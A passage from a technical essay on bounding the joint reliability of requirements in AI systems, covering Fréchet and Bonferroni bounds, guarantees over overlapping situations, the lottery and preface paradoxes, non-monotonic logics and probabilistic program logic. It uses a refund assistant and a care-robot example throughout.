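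Harada and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the joint score without testing every combination. They fitted a logistic regression on the number of instructions to results for up to nine instructions, and it predicted the scores for ten with an average error of 0.03. This prediction is much more informative than the union bound when there are many requirements, but it is only a forecast, and a new combination of instructions could still interact badly.

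### When the independence product is too high or too low

Engineers call a system that succeeds only if every component succeeds a series system, and they often estimate its reliability by multiplying the components' reliabilities. For two requirements, the error in this estimate is exactly their covariance:

P(B and C|A) − xy = Cov(B, C)

If meeting one requirement makes the other more likely, the covariance is positive and the product of their probabilities is too low. If it makes the other less likely, the covariance is negative and the product is too high, as with steps in a chain. For example, angry messages might both confuse the refund step and provoke rude replies, so both failures would affect the same customers. Alternatively, the assistant might be curt when it rightly refuses a refund and friendly when it wrongly grants one, so the failures would affect different customers.

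With the shop's figures, the product can be too high by at most 0.0785 × 0.02, or about 0.0016, and too low by at most 0.018, so assuming independence causes fairly little error here. The error can be much larger with 20 requirements at 0.95 each, where the product is 0.358 but the true probability that all of them hold could be 0.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two copies of one model on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, with the second copy working from the first one's output, and used fixed code to check each copy against its own contract. The first kept its contract on 3,634 tasks and the second on 3,771. Given these totals, the Fréchet bounds allow both to succeed on anywhere from 1,405 to 3,634 tasks, and independence predicts about 2,284. Both actually succeeded on 3,582, close to the maximum, so multiplying the two success rates would have badly underestimated the reliability of this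 series system. The two copies also often failed together, which makes one less useful for catching the other's mistakes.

With three requirements, the error has two parts. Write z for P(T|A). Then

P(B and C and T|A) − xyz = Cov(B, C and T) + x × Cov(C, T)

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove the general version for any number of components. The first covariance compares one requirement with the other two jointly, so testing the requirements in pairs may not reveal the error. Suppose we toss two fair coins. The first requirement holds if the first coin shows heads, the second if the second coin does, and the third if the coins differ. Each holds half the time, so the product of their probabilities is 1/8. Any two are independent, but the three never hold together. If the third requirement is instead that the coins match, all three hold a quarter of the time.

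### Four bounds for an agent with three safety layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply these ideas to agents. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three residents and bring water if needed. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits. An operational layer then checks that conditions in the building allow the robot to act, and a functional layer controls its movements to prevent collisions and excessive force. The system is safe only if all three layers do their job, which makes it a series system.

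For illustration, the paper sets the layers' reliabilities at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. It gives four formulas for the probability that the system is safe:

- **B1** adds the three reliabilities and subtracts 2, which gives 0.770. This is the Fréchet floor.
- **B2** adds to B1 the probability that each pair of layers fails together. At 0.02 for each of the three pairs, this gives 0.830. The paper presents it as a better lower bound.
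- **B3** is 1 minus the exact probability that at least one layer fails. With a probability of 0.004 that all three fail together, it gives 0.826.
- **B4** uses the chain rule. It multiplies the user layer's reliability by the operational layer's reliability given that the user layer succeeded, and then by the functional layer's reliability given that both succeeded. With 0.94 and 0.96 for the last two, it gives 0.857.

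B1 is correct, and B3 and B4 are exact formulas. But B2 cannot be a lower bound, because its value in the appendix, 0.830, is higher than the exact value given there, 0.826.

B2 is too high by exactly the probability that all three layers fail, because it omits the last term of the formula for the probability that at least one layer fails. That formula adds the three single failure probabilities, subtracts the probabilities that each pair fails together, and adds back the probability that all three fail. A task on which all three layers fail is added three times and subtracted three times, so without the last term it counts as no failure.

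This is a case of the Bonferroni inequalities, which *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) restates and sharpens. Stopping the exact formula after the single probabilities overestimates the chance of a failure, and stopping after the pairs underestimates it. B2 stops after the pairs, so it is an upper bound on the probability that the system is safe.

With other figures the error is serious. Suppose all three layers always fail together, with probability 0.1, as in the stacked drawing above. B1 is then 0.7, and adding 0.3 for the three pairs makes B2 equal to 1. This would mean the system is perfectly safe, but the true probability that it is safe is 0.9.

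According to the appendix, B2 remains a valid lower bound until the co-failure rate per pair reaches 0.077, where B2 reaches 1. But B2 can exceed the true probability while it is still below 1. The rate also cannot reach 0.077 for every pair, because the user layer fails only 5% of the time and cannot fail together with another layer more often than that.

B3 and B4 should also agree, since both are exact. They differ because the paper's illustrative inputs do not describe the same system. If the operational layer succeeds on 94% of the tasks on which the user layer succeeds, both succeed on 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of tasks. Since they fail on 5% and 10% of tasks separately, they must then fail together on 4.3%, not the 2% used for B3. With B3's co-failure rates, the conditional reliabilities would be about 0.916 and 0.949, and B4 would also give 0.826. The paper reports a gain of seven percentage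 points over the independence product of 0.787 and attributes it to earlier layers filtering out bad plans. With consistent inputs, the gain is four points.

The paper is right that strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's reliability fell to 0.75, the whole system's reliability would be at most 0.75 (the Fréchet upper bound), however reliable the other two layers were.

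### A valid floor from pairwise failures

Knowing how often pairs fail together can still raise the floor. Let S₁ be the sum of the m single failure probabilities, and S₂ the sum of the probabilities that both members of a pair fail, over all pairs. Then

P(all m requirements hold|A) ≥ 1 − S₁ + (2/m)S₂

To see why, consider a task that fails k of the m requirements. It adds k to the count of single failures and k(k − 1)/2 to the count of pairs. After we subtract 2/m for each pair, the task counts for

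k − k(k − 1)/m = k(m − k + 1)/m

This equals 1 when k is 1 or m, and is more than 1 in between. Every task with a failure therefore counts at least once, so S₁ − (2/m)S₂ is at least the probability of a failure. Adler and colleagues note that no larger multiple of S₂ would be safe in general, because the formula is already exact when all the requirements always fail together. With two requirements, 2/m is 1, so adding the whole co-failure probability is correct. B2 also adds the whole co-failure probability with three requirements, where it is safe to add only two thirds of it.

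| Probability that all three layers succeed | Robot example | Layers that always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet floor (B1) | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| Pairwise floor, 1 − S₁ + (2/3)S₂ | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| Exact value (B3) | 0.826 | 0.900 |
| B2, in fact a ceiling | 0.830 | 1.000 |

For the robot, the pairwise rates put the probability that the system is safe between 0.81 and 0.83. The exact value is 0.830 minus the probability that all three layers fail together, which is at most 0.02 because all three cannot fail together more often than any two of them do.

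If testers know the co-failure rate of each pair separately, they can often do better with a bound that Yang and colleagues attribute to Hunter. They draw the requirements as points, connect them all with m − 1 lines that form no loop, and add the co-failure probability of each joined pair to the Fréchet floor. This never adds too much, because the floor subtracts a task with k failures k times, and the lines add it back at most k − 1 times. Suppose the robot's user and operational layers fail together 4% of the time, its operational and functional layers 2%, and its user and functional layers never. The formula with two thirds of S₂ still gives 0.81, but joining the two pairs that fail together gives 0.83, which is exact in this case.

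Pairwise rates can help even when failures don't overlap unusually often. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) considers four events with probabilities 0.35, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.20. If these are failure rates and nothing else is known, the probability that all four requirements hold is at least 0.13. If every pair of failures is independent, Hunter's bound raises this floor to 0.312, and the paper shows that no higher floor can be guaranteed from the same information. Full independence would give a probability of 0.366, but to use that figure, testers would also have to rule out dependence among three or four failures, as in the coin example.

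## What follows from guarantees joined by "or"?

The refund assistant issues the right refund with a polite reply for at least 90.15% of the requests in its tested population. Suppose those requests all concern returned goods, and the shop now wants the assistant to handle cancellations too. Separate tests support a guarantee of 85% for cancellations. Some customers return a mug and cancel a kettle in the same message. If such mixed requests may be common, the shop can guarantee only 77.8% for returns and cancellations together, rather than the 85% we might expect.

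Here "or" joins two situations, and the shop wants to know P(C|A or A′). Adding the second situation can weaken the guarantee because it then has to cover more requests. "Or" can also join two results, as when the assistant runs two order finders and needs only one to be right. The shop then wants to know P(B or C|A), which is at least as high as both P(B|A) and P(C|A) because either result is enough.

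### Either of two situations

The disjunction rule can lose some reliability. Suppose A and A′ each cover 1,000 requests, and C holds for 900 requests in each group. The reliability of the combined group depends on which requests the two groups share.

| Requests | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| In A only | 100, all fail | 900, all succeed |
| In both A and A′ | 900, all succeed | 100, all fail |
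| In A′ only | 100, all fail | 900, all succeed |
| Reliability for A or A′ | 900/1,100 = 0.818 | 1,800/1,900 = 0.947 |

In the worst case, both groups have the same 900 successes but no failures in common. The combined group contains those successes only once but contains every failure from both groups, so its reliability is lower than that of either group. In the best case, the groups share their failures instead.

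The same reasoning gives a bound for any figures. Let x be P(C|A) and y be P(C|A′), and let S and F be the numbers of successes and failures in the combined group. A contains at most S successes, and it has (1 − x)/x failures for each success, so it contains at most S(1 − x)/x failures. Likewise, A′ contains at most S(1 − y)/y. Every failure is in A or A′, so

F ≤ S × ((1 − x)/x + (1 − y)/y)

Reliability is S/(S + F), which is lowest when F is as large as this allows. Substituting that value of F gives the lower bound below. Swapping successes and failures in the argument gives the upper bound.

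xy/(x + y − xy) ≤ P(C|A or A′) ≤ (x + y − 2xy)/(1 − xy)

Gilio proves that every value in this range is possible. The lower bound rises with x and y, so it still holds when x and y are minimums rather than exact values.

For returns at 0.9015 and cancellations at 0.85, the floor is 0.766/0.985, or about 0.778. The assistant would perform this badly if, for example, all 9,015 mixed requests succeeded but all 985 requests for returns alone and all 1,591 for cancellations alone failed. This pattern is unlikely, since mixed requests are probably harder than the others, but the two test results do not rule it out.

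Both tests must include mixed requests in their usual proportion. If both teams leave them out, neither guarantee covers them. If mixed requests make up a tenth of all requests, they could all fail, and the floor would be 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

### What the overlap is worth

In terms of failure allowances, the disjunction rule turns ε₁ and ε₂ into

(ε₁ + ε₂ − 2ε₁ε₂)/(1 − ε₁ε₂)

For the shop this is 0.222, slightly less than the sum of 0.2485 that the conjunction rule would give. Makinson (2012) derives the simpler floor xy in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* and asks whether a tighter one exists. For the shop, xy is 0.766. Gilio's earlier formula is tighter because it divides xy by x + y − xy, which is never more than 1. It gives the highest floor that can be guaranteed from x and y alone.

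Information about the overlap can raise the lower bound further, as Gilio's party example shows. If Linda comes, the party is quiet with probability at least 0.72, by the cut rule. If Steve comes, Linda also comes with probability at least 0.95, and if both come, the party is quiet with probability at least 0.9. By the cut rule again, the party is quiet with probability at least 0.855 if Steve comes. The disjunction rule combines these two results into a lower bound of 0.642 on the probability that the party is quiet if Linda or Steve comes.

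A direct count gives a better bound. Suppose Linda and Steve both attend 760 parties. Steve comes to at least 80% of Linda's parties, so Linda attends at most 950. Linda comes to at least 95% of Steve's, so Steve attends at most 800. At least one of them is present at no more than 950 + 800 − 760 = 990 parties. At least 684 of the 760 parties with both are quiet, so the fraction of quiet parties among those with at least one of them is at least 684/990, or about 0.691.

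Applying the rules in turn gave a lower figure because their worst cases can't occur together. In the disjunction rule's worst case, none of the parties that both Linda and Steve attend are noisy. Steve is at 80% of Linda's parties, so at most 20% of hers could then be noisy, but the rule allowed for 28%.

The shop can apply the same idea by counting its requests. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 600 are only for returns, 350 are only for cancellations and 50 are for both. The 650 requests that involve a return include at most about 64 failures, and the 400 that involve a cancellation include at most 60. At most 124 requests fail, so the assistant is at least 87.6% reliable on this mix. That is nearly ten points above the floor of 0.778, and the shop needed no further tests of the assistant.

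### Many overlapping situations

The loss grows with the number of situations. If each of n situations has a failure allowance of ε, the floor for all of them together is

(1 − ε)/(1 + (n − 1)ε)

*Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2013) illustrates this with a disease and its symptoms. Suppose that, for each of ten symptoms, 90% of the people with it have the disease. Among people with at least one symptom, the share with the disease could be as low as 47%. This happens if 900 people have the disease and all ten symptoms, while each symptom also occurs on its own in 100 people without the disease. Then 900 of the 1,000 people with any given symptom have the disease, but only 900 of the 1,900 people with at least one symptom do.

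| Number of situations | Reliability in each | Floor if they can overlap | Floor if they exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.908 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.99 |

The floor approaches 0 as n grows but, unlike the floor for conjunction, never reaches it. Test reports that sort requests by tag, such as "gift", "paid by card" or "angry customer", can have this problem. Each request counts in the score for every tag it has, so a request with ten tags counts in ten scores. If the requests with many tags are the ones that succeed, every score can be well above the system's overall reliability.

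The shop can also start from the guarantee it wants and calculate the test results it needs. To guarantee 0.90 for two overlapping situations with equal reliability, it needs about 0.947 in each, and for ten situations about 0.989 in each. If returns stay at 0.9015 and the shop wants 0.85 for returns and cancellations together, it needs about 0.937 for cancellations.

### Situations that exclude each other

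If no request is both a return and a cancellation, the combined reliability is a weighted average. Let w be the share of requests that are returns. Then

P(C|A or A′) = wx + (1 − w)y

An average lies between the numbers it averages, so the floor is the smaller of x and y. For the shop it is 0.85, compared with 0.778 when the two kinds can overlap. The shop can't guarantee more than 0.85 without knowing the mix, because nearly all the requests might be cancellations. Makinson points out that this version of the disjunction rule works even when "usually" means "with probability at least t" for a fixed t, because if both situations reach the threshold, so does their combination. In the general version, the combination can fall below the threshold, as the two guarantees of 0.9 showed.

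Overlap causes a loss only when successes and failures overlap to different degrees. Makinson describes a rule, due to Paris and Simmonds, in which the situations overlap but nothing is lost. Suppose a shop sells only books, clothes and furniture, and each request concerns one of them. The assistant is tested on each pair of categories: books and clothes, clothes and furniture, and books and furniture. If it is at least 90% reliable on each pair, it is at least 90% reliable overall. Every request belongs to exactly two of the pairs, so adding the three results counts every success and every failure twice, which leaves the proportions unchanged.

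A developer can make situations exclusive by adding a router, a step that sends each request down exactly one path. Suppose A now means "the router sends the request down the returns path" and A′ means "the router sends it down the cancellations path". No request meets both conditions, even if the customer wants both a return and a cancellation. The router doesn't have to sort requests correctly, because any cancellations it sends down the returns path belong to A, and a reliability measured on A already includes them.

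The shop must therefore measure each path on the requests that the router sends to it. Suppose it tested the returns path on all requests that involve a return, and the router then sends the mixed ones down the cancellations path. If mixed requests were a fifth of that test, all the failures might be among the other four fifths. The cautious monotony bound then lowers the floor for the returns path from 0.9015 to 1 − 0.0985/0.8, or about 0.877. The overall floor would still be 0.85 if the cancellations path had been at least that reliable in a test that included mixed requests. But if most of the returns path's successes were on mixed requests, the test would no longer support that path's guarantee.

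### No loss with per-input guarantees

Per-input guarantees avoid the loss without a router. Suppose the assistant succeeds with probability at least 0.9015 on each return and at least 0.85 on each cancellation. Any request that is a return, a cancellation or both then succeeds with probability at least 0.85, because at least one guarantee applies to it. A request that is both succeeds with probability at least 0.9015, because both guarantees apply. In general, the guaranteed probability is the lowest of the separate figures, or min(x, y) for two situations, regardless of how many situations there are or how much they overlap.

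The worst case for population guarantees is impossible here because it requires requests that always fail, and a per-input guarantee of 0.85 excludes such requests. The case rule of program logic, which covers programs that branch, relies on the same argument.

### Either of two results

Suppose the shop adds a backup to its order finder. The main finder searches by name and address, and the backup searches by date and amount. Let B be the event that the main finder is right and C the event that the backup is right. The probabilities x = P(B|A) and y = P(C|A) are measured on the same population of refund requests.

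The requests on which at least one finder is right include all those on which the main finder is right, and all those on which the backup is. The probability that at least one is right is therefore at least x and at least y. By the union bound it is at most x + y, and it cannot exceed 1. So

max(x, y) ≤ P(B or C|A) ≤ min(1, x + y)

With x = 0.97 and y = 0.90, the main finder fails on 300 of 10,000 requests and the backup on 1,000. If the backup's failures include all 300 of the main finder's, at least one finder is right on 9,700 requests. If they include none of the 300, at least one is right on all 10,000. If the two fail independently, both fail on 30 requests. Without knowing how the failures overlap, the shop can guarantee only 0.97, the same as with the main finder alone.

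A backup's own success rate is a poor guide to its value. The gift-blind order finder fails on exactly the 30 gift requests in every 1,000, so a backup that is right on 97% of requests is useless if it is gift-blind too. A backup that only reads gift receipts finds the order for just those 30 requests, a success rate of 3%, but with it the pair is right every time. The first backup puts the pair at the lower end of the range, and the second puts it at the upper end.

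To guarantee an improvement, the shop has to test the backup on the requests where the main finder fails. Let v be the backup's success rate on those requests, P(C|A and not B). Gilio and Sanfilippo show that the probability that at least one finder is right is then exactly

x + v − xv

which equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − v). This is the chain rule applied to failures, so it does not assume independence. If the backup finds the right order for at least 60% of the main finder's failures, the floor rises from 0.97 to 0.988. Such a test needs many requests, because the main finder fails on only about 3 in 100. To collect 100 failures, the shop would have to check about 3,300 requests.

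A modest correlation between failures can remove more than a third of a backup's benefit. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the probability of "A or B" at any possible correlation between A and B. For the shop's two finders, a correlation of 0.2 raises the number of requests on which both fail from 30 to about 132 in 10,000. At about 0.53, the highest correlation these failure rates allow, both fail on 300 in 10,000 and the backup is useless.

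All these figures count a request as a success if either finder is right, but the refund step needs a single order. If the main finder fails visibly, for example by returning no order, the assistant can use the backup's answer. If the finders return different orders, the assistant has to choose and may choose wrongly. Suppose it picks the right order on 98% of the requests where at least one finder returns it. The guarantee for the chosen order is then 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951, which is lower than the main finder's guarantee on its own.

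## Can "usually" keep its meaning through many combinations?

Suppose the shop replaces percentages with the word "usually", meaning a probability of at least 0.9. Its assistant usually finds the right order, and when it has the right order, it usually issues the right refund. The shop can't conclude that refund requests usually end in the right refund, because cut guarantees a probability of only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Conjunction lowers the guarantee from 0.9 to 0.80 for two requirements, and disjunction lowers it to 0.818 for two overlapping situations, so these guarantees also fall short of "usually".

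A stricter definition of "usually" doesn't help. If it means a probability of at least 0.999, two requirements that each hold with probability 0.999 may both hold with a probability of only 0.998, which is below the threshold. The same happens at every threshold between 0 and 1.

### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented a form of this problem in 1959. In his example, a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999999, which seems high enough to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If we may always join accepted statements with "and", we must accept that no ticket will win, although we know one will.

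For any probability threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces statements that each meet the threshold but can't all be true. At 0.9, ten tickets are enough, because each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing but one must win. Nine statements at 0.9 can't contradict one another, because by the union bound the probability that any of them is false is at most 0.9. In general, a contradiction needs at least 1/(1 − r) statements for a threshold r, so a higher threshold allows more statements before a contradiction is possible but never rules one out.

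Makinson published the related preface paradox in 1965, after noticing that a textbook's author was confident of each claim in the book but admitted in the preface that errors must remain. The author had good reason for each of these beliefs, but they could not all be true. The same problem arises in a long research report written by an agent. If each of its 300 statements is correct with probability 0.99, the report contains three errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the report is free of errors only about 5% of the time.

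Kyburg concluded that we must restrict the conjunction rule, and called the habit of always applying it "conjunctivitis". He argued that refusing to accept anything uncertain instead would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. It would also leave the shop with no usable guarantee for a step that sometimes fails. Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. This is reasonable when only a large number of them together produce the contradiction and removing it would take a lot of work. The textbook's author should keep checking the claims, but only while the extra accuracy is worth the effort.

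An agent that reasons in words may make Kyburg's mistake. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models, most with downloadable weights, yes-or-no questions about inferences with "probably". Some questions tested the step from "probably B" and "probably C" to "probably B and C". Many models favoured one answer whatever the question, so the researchers scored each model on its accuracy when "yes" was right or its accuracy when "no" was right, whichever was lower. Only nine models did better than chance over the whole benchmark.

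### Adams's reading

Adams's reading of "usually" requires that sufficiently probable premises make the conclusion as probable as we like, without setting a fixed threshold. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that if each premise has probability at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has probability at least 1 − ε. Conjunction of two premises meets this requirement with δ = ε/2.

All the rules of System P pass it too. System P is the best known of the logics that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor described in 1990. The last column below shows how reliable each premise must be to guarantee a reliability of 0.99 for the conclusion.

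| Rule | From | Infer | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | (no premises) | given A, usually A | none |
| Left logical equivalence | given A, usually C, where A and A′ are logically equivalent | given A′, usually C | 0.9900 |
| Right weakening | given A, usually B, where B implies C | given A, usually C | 0.9900 |
| Cautious monotony | given A, usually B; given A, usually C | given A and B, usually C | 0.9901 |
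| Conjunction | given A, usually B; given A, usually C | given A, usually B and C | 0.9950 |
| Disjunction | given A, usually C; given A′, usually C | given A or A′, usually C | 0.9950 |

Cut follows from these rules and also needs about 0.9950.

Adams's test rejects some inferences, including plain monotony, which goes from "given A, usually C" to "given A and B, usually C" for any B. The gift-blind order finder is a counterexample. It fails on every gift, but its overall reliability can be as close to 1 as we like if gifts are rare enough. So any reliability below 1 on refund requests in general, however high, guarantees nothing about gifts.

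Makinson reports an attempt by Johnson and Parikh to preserve monotony in a weaker, statistical form. If a step succeeds on 95% of requests, it succeeds almost as often in nearly all randomly chosen subgroups. But the groups a shop cares about are not random. Gifts, for example, have something in common, and the step may be unable to handle it.

### Dividing a failure allowance

Adams's test shows that some level of precision is enough, but not how high that level is. *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems* (Thorn and Schurz, 2013) restates a theorem of Adams that gives a general bound. However many steps of System P an argument takes, its conclusion fails with probability at most the sum of the premises' failure probabilities. Each premise counts once, even if the argument uses it several times. In Gilio's party example, three premises with allowances of 0.2, 0.1 and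 0.05 imply that the party is usually quiet if Linda or Steve comes. The allowances sum to 0.35, so the conclusion's probability is at least 0.65. Applying the rules in turn gave a lower floor of 0.642, because that method counts one premise twice.

To reach a target, the shop must therefore divide its failure allowance among the premises. A target of 0.99 over 50 requirements leaves 0.01/50 = 0.0002 for each, or one failure in 5,000 requests. With 1,000 requirements, each may fail only once in 100,000 requests. The other two rules allow only slightly more, with 0.000201 per step for a chain of 50 steps and 0.000202 per situation for 50 overlapping situations.

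For any given number of premises, some level of reliability short of certainty is enough, but no such level is enough for every number. Makinson objects that Adams's reading brings the lottery paradox back because it restores conjunction without reservation. The definition can be defended on the grounds that the lottery's premises aren't reliable enough. To guarantee any positive probability that all million tickets lose, the failure allowances would have to add up to less than 1, and they add up to exactly 1. But someone who writes only "usually" can't see that the premises fall short. Developers also can't make a model as reliable as they like, so a proof that some level of reliability would be enough may be of little use to them.

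Unequal shares can make testing cheaper. Suppose checking a refund costs four times as much as checking the tone of a reply, and the number of checks needed is inversely proportional to the allowance. The total cost is then lowest when each allowance is proportional to the square root of the cost per check, which gives refunds twice the allowance of tone. This saves only 10% compared with equal shares, and the shop may prefer a stricter limit on refunds because those errors do more harm.

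Premises that can substitute for each other add less to the total allowance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement by Adams that weights each premise by how essential it is to the argument. Suppose the shop promises a polite reply and the right order from at least one of two order finders. The allowances are 0.02 for politeness, 0.03 for the main finder and 0.10 for the backup, which add up to 0.15. Each finder counts only half, because the argument fails only if both are removed, and this lowers the total to 0.085. Leaving the backup out of the argument lowers it further, to 0.05, so including a weak premise can make a guarantee look worse than it is.

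### Rules that hold at a fixed threshold

Some inference rules preserve any probability threshold r. If every premise has probability at least r, so does the conclusion. The philosopher James Hawthorne collected six such rules in a system called O. Two of them are reflexivity and left logical equivalence, and the other four have short proofs.

- **Right weakening.** If B implies C, then every case of A in which B holds is also one in which C holds. So P(C|A) ≥ P(B|A) ≥ r.
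- **Very cautious monotony.** From "given A, usually B and C", infer "given A and B, usually C". The new probability is P(B and C|A) divided by P(B|A). Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make it smaller, so it is still at least r.
- **Exclusive disjunction.** If A and A′ never occur together, P(C|A or A′) is a weighted average of P(C|A) and P(C|A′), so it is at least r.
- **Weak conjunction.** If B usually holds given A, and C never fails given A, then "B and C" is exactly as probable as B.

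If fixed code makes it impossible to refund more than the customer paid, weak conjunction lets the shop's developers add that limit to any guarantee without lowering it. Very cautious monotony is weaker than cautious monotony because its premise covers B and C together rather than separately. With separate guarantees of 0.9 for B and C, P(C|A and B) may be as low as 0.889.

*The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference* (Hawthorne and Makinson, 2007) separates rules that suit fixed probabilities from rules that suit reasoning without numbers. Ordinary conjunction marks the boundary, because adding it to System O gives all of System P. *Probabilistic consequence relations* (Égré and Ripley, 2024) finds a similar loss for unconditional statements, where the logic that preserves a probability threshold is weaker than classical logic.

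Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that System O yields every rule that infers one "usually" statement from finitely many others and holds at every fixed threshold. *O Is Not Enough* (Paris and Simmonds, 2009) disproved this. One of its simplest counterexamples is the rule that the previous section illustrated with books, clothes and furniture. The inference needs the guarantees for all three pairs of categories at once, and Makinson shows that no sequence of System O's rules, which combine at most two guarantees at a time, can reach the same conclusion. Paris and Simmonds also prove that no finite list of such rules is complete, though they give an infinite list that is. A developer doesn't need the list, because a computer can check any particular inference by writing its premises as inequalities and looking for a way to add them up that gives the conclusion.

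System O also lacks another valid rule because that rule's conclusion joins two claims with "or". If the assistant is 90% reliable on returns and cancellations together, and no request is both, then it is at least 90% reliable on returns or at least 90% reliable on cancellations. This is because the combined reliability is an average of the two, and an average can't be higher than both. We can't tell from the rule which of the two meets the 90% level.

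### Beliefs that stay probable

Others have tried to keep conjunction by being stricter about what counts as accepted. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) studies a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. A statement is stable if learning anything compatible with it leaves its probability above a threshold. We then accept the strongest stable statement and everything it implies. This preserves conjunction, because a statement that implies both B and C also implies "B and C". Leitgeb's rule also permits a strong form of monotony. If we accept C given A, we also accept C given "A and B", unless we accept "not B" given A.

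However, Cut fails. Suppose a customer's message is about a mug with probability 0.40, a kettle with probability 0.35 or a lamp with probability 0.25, and the threshold is 0.5. We accept "mug or kettle" because it is stable: its probability stays above 0.5 whether we rule out the mug (0.35/0.60 = 0.58) or the kettle (0.40/0.65 = 0.62). If we then learn that the message is about one of those two, the mug's probability rises to 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, and we accept "mug". Cut would let us accept "mug" from the start, when its probability is only 0.40.

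Disjunction fails even when the situations exclude each other. Mierzewski's example is an urn with four red, three green and three blue balls, again with a threshold of 0.5. If we learn that a ball is red or blue, we accept that it is not blue, because red has probability 4/7. If we learn that it is green, we know it is not blue. But before learning anything, we do not accept "not blue", even though its probability is 0.7, because learning that the ball is green or blue would lower that probability to 0.5, which is not above the threshold.

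Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin object that if people know they will accept a statement whatever they learn, they should accept it already. Mierzewski replies that some failure of this kind may be unavoidable. Kelly and Lin themselves proved that, under plausible assumptions, no rule that agrees with the usual way of updating probabilities can satisfy both disjunction and the strong form of monotony.

Their own rule keeps all of System P instead. It rules out every possibility that is less than 1/q times as likely as the most likely one, for some fixed q. But it can accept an improbable conclusion. Suppose q is 10 and a refund went wrong for one of 101 reasons. The first has probability 0.10, and the other hundred have probability 0.009 each. The rule eliminates all hundred and accepts the first reason, which is wrong 90% of the time.

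Stable belief has a different drawback for tested systems, because whether a statement may be accepted depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. With a threshold of 0.5, a statement is stable only if each outcome that makes it true is more probable than all the outcomes that make it false combined. Suppose the order finder succeeds on 970 of 1,000 equally likely requests. If the shop treats each request as a separate outcome, each success has probability 0.001, which is below the 0.03 for all the failures, so "the finder is right" is not stable. If the shop distinguishes only "right" and "wrong", the same statement is stable at 0.97. This dependence makes stability a poor standard for population guarantees.

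### Carrying numbers or accepting weaker rules

The shop can keep one meaning for "usually" by using only rules that hold at a fixed threshold. Otherwise, it can keep the cut, conjunction and disjunction rules and record the failure allowance at each stage.

Thorn and Schurz compared weak and strong rules in computer simulations. A gambler inferred conclusions, each with a lower bound on its probability, and took bets on them at any price below that bound. The best balance of risk and reward came from System Z, which is stronger than System P because it assumes that extra details are irrelevant unless a premise indicates otherwise. They conclude that any improvement on System Z would probably come from slightly stronger rules, not weaker ones. This counts against System O as a general guide to decisions.

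A gambler can tolerate some false bounds, but a guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. System Z lets us infer from "refund requests usually get the right order" that gift requests usually do too, with the same failure allowance. That conclusion is completely wrong for the gift-blind finder.

For guarantees, it is better to track the allowances and use the weaker rules wherever they apply, because those rules don't add allowances together. Makinson's bookkeeping method leaves the allowance unchanged for rules with one premise, takes the larger of the two allowances for System O's two-premise rules, and adds them for ordinary conjunction. Suppose a router sends returns down one path, with an allowance of 0.0985, and cancellations down another, with an allowance of 0.15, and each allowance is based on the requests that path actually receives. The combined allowance is 0.15. If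 the assistant must also log each request correctly, with an allowance of 0.01, the total is 0.16. Adding all three would give 0.2585.

Even careful tracking of probability bounds can lead to a weak conclusion, as another part of the party example shows. If Linda comes, the party is great with probability at least 0.95 and quiet with probability at least 0.72. But a quiet party has at least a 0.8 probability of not being great. Under Adams's reading, this implies that Linda usually stays away. Gilio applies the rules one at a time and gets a lower bound of 0.47 on the probability that she stays away, so she could still come more often than not.

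Counting the parties directly gives a much better answer. Suppose Linda came to 300 of 1,000 parties. At least 67% of those, or 201, would be both great and quiet. Since at most a fifth of quiet parties are great, there would have to be at least 1,005 quiet parties, but there are only 1,000 parties in total. Linda therefore stays away more than 70% of the time, and the exact minimum is about 72.4%.

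Computers can find such floors with linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, which Gilio's algorithms use. Using a computer also avoids arithmetic slips like the one in the same worked example, where Gilio adds 0.0625 and 0.1 and gets 0.0725. But the direct form of the calculation needs a variable for every combination of events, and twenty requirements have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. For long chains, the simple sums are therefore often more practical.

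## How do the rules apply to a whole program that calls models?

A real refund assistant is a program that handles made-to-order goods differently from ordinary ones and retries when the payment service is busy. Its developers could apply cut, conjunction and disjunction to every route through the code, but the number of routes grows quickly. A program logic lets them work through the code line by line instead. Barthe and colleagues designed one such logic, aHL, for programs that draw random numbers. In an aHL proof, a single number carried from line to line bounds the probability that anything has gone wrong so far.

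### The statements and rules of aHL

A statement in aHL has the form

⊢ᵦ c : Φ ⟹ Ψ

where c is a piece of code, Φ is a precondition and Ψ is a postcondition. It is true if, from every starting state that meets Φ, running c ends in a state that breaks Ψ with probability at most β. So β is a failure allowance, and the guarantee is a per-input one. Φ and Ψ are ordinary claims about a single state, such as "the order belongs to this customer", and all the probability is in β. For code without random draws, aHL with β = 0 is the same as Hoare logic, the classic method of proving programs correct.

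The main rules give these bounds:

| Rule | What it combines | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
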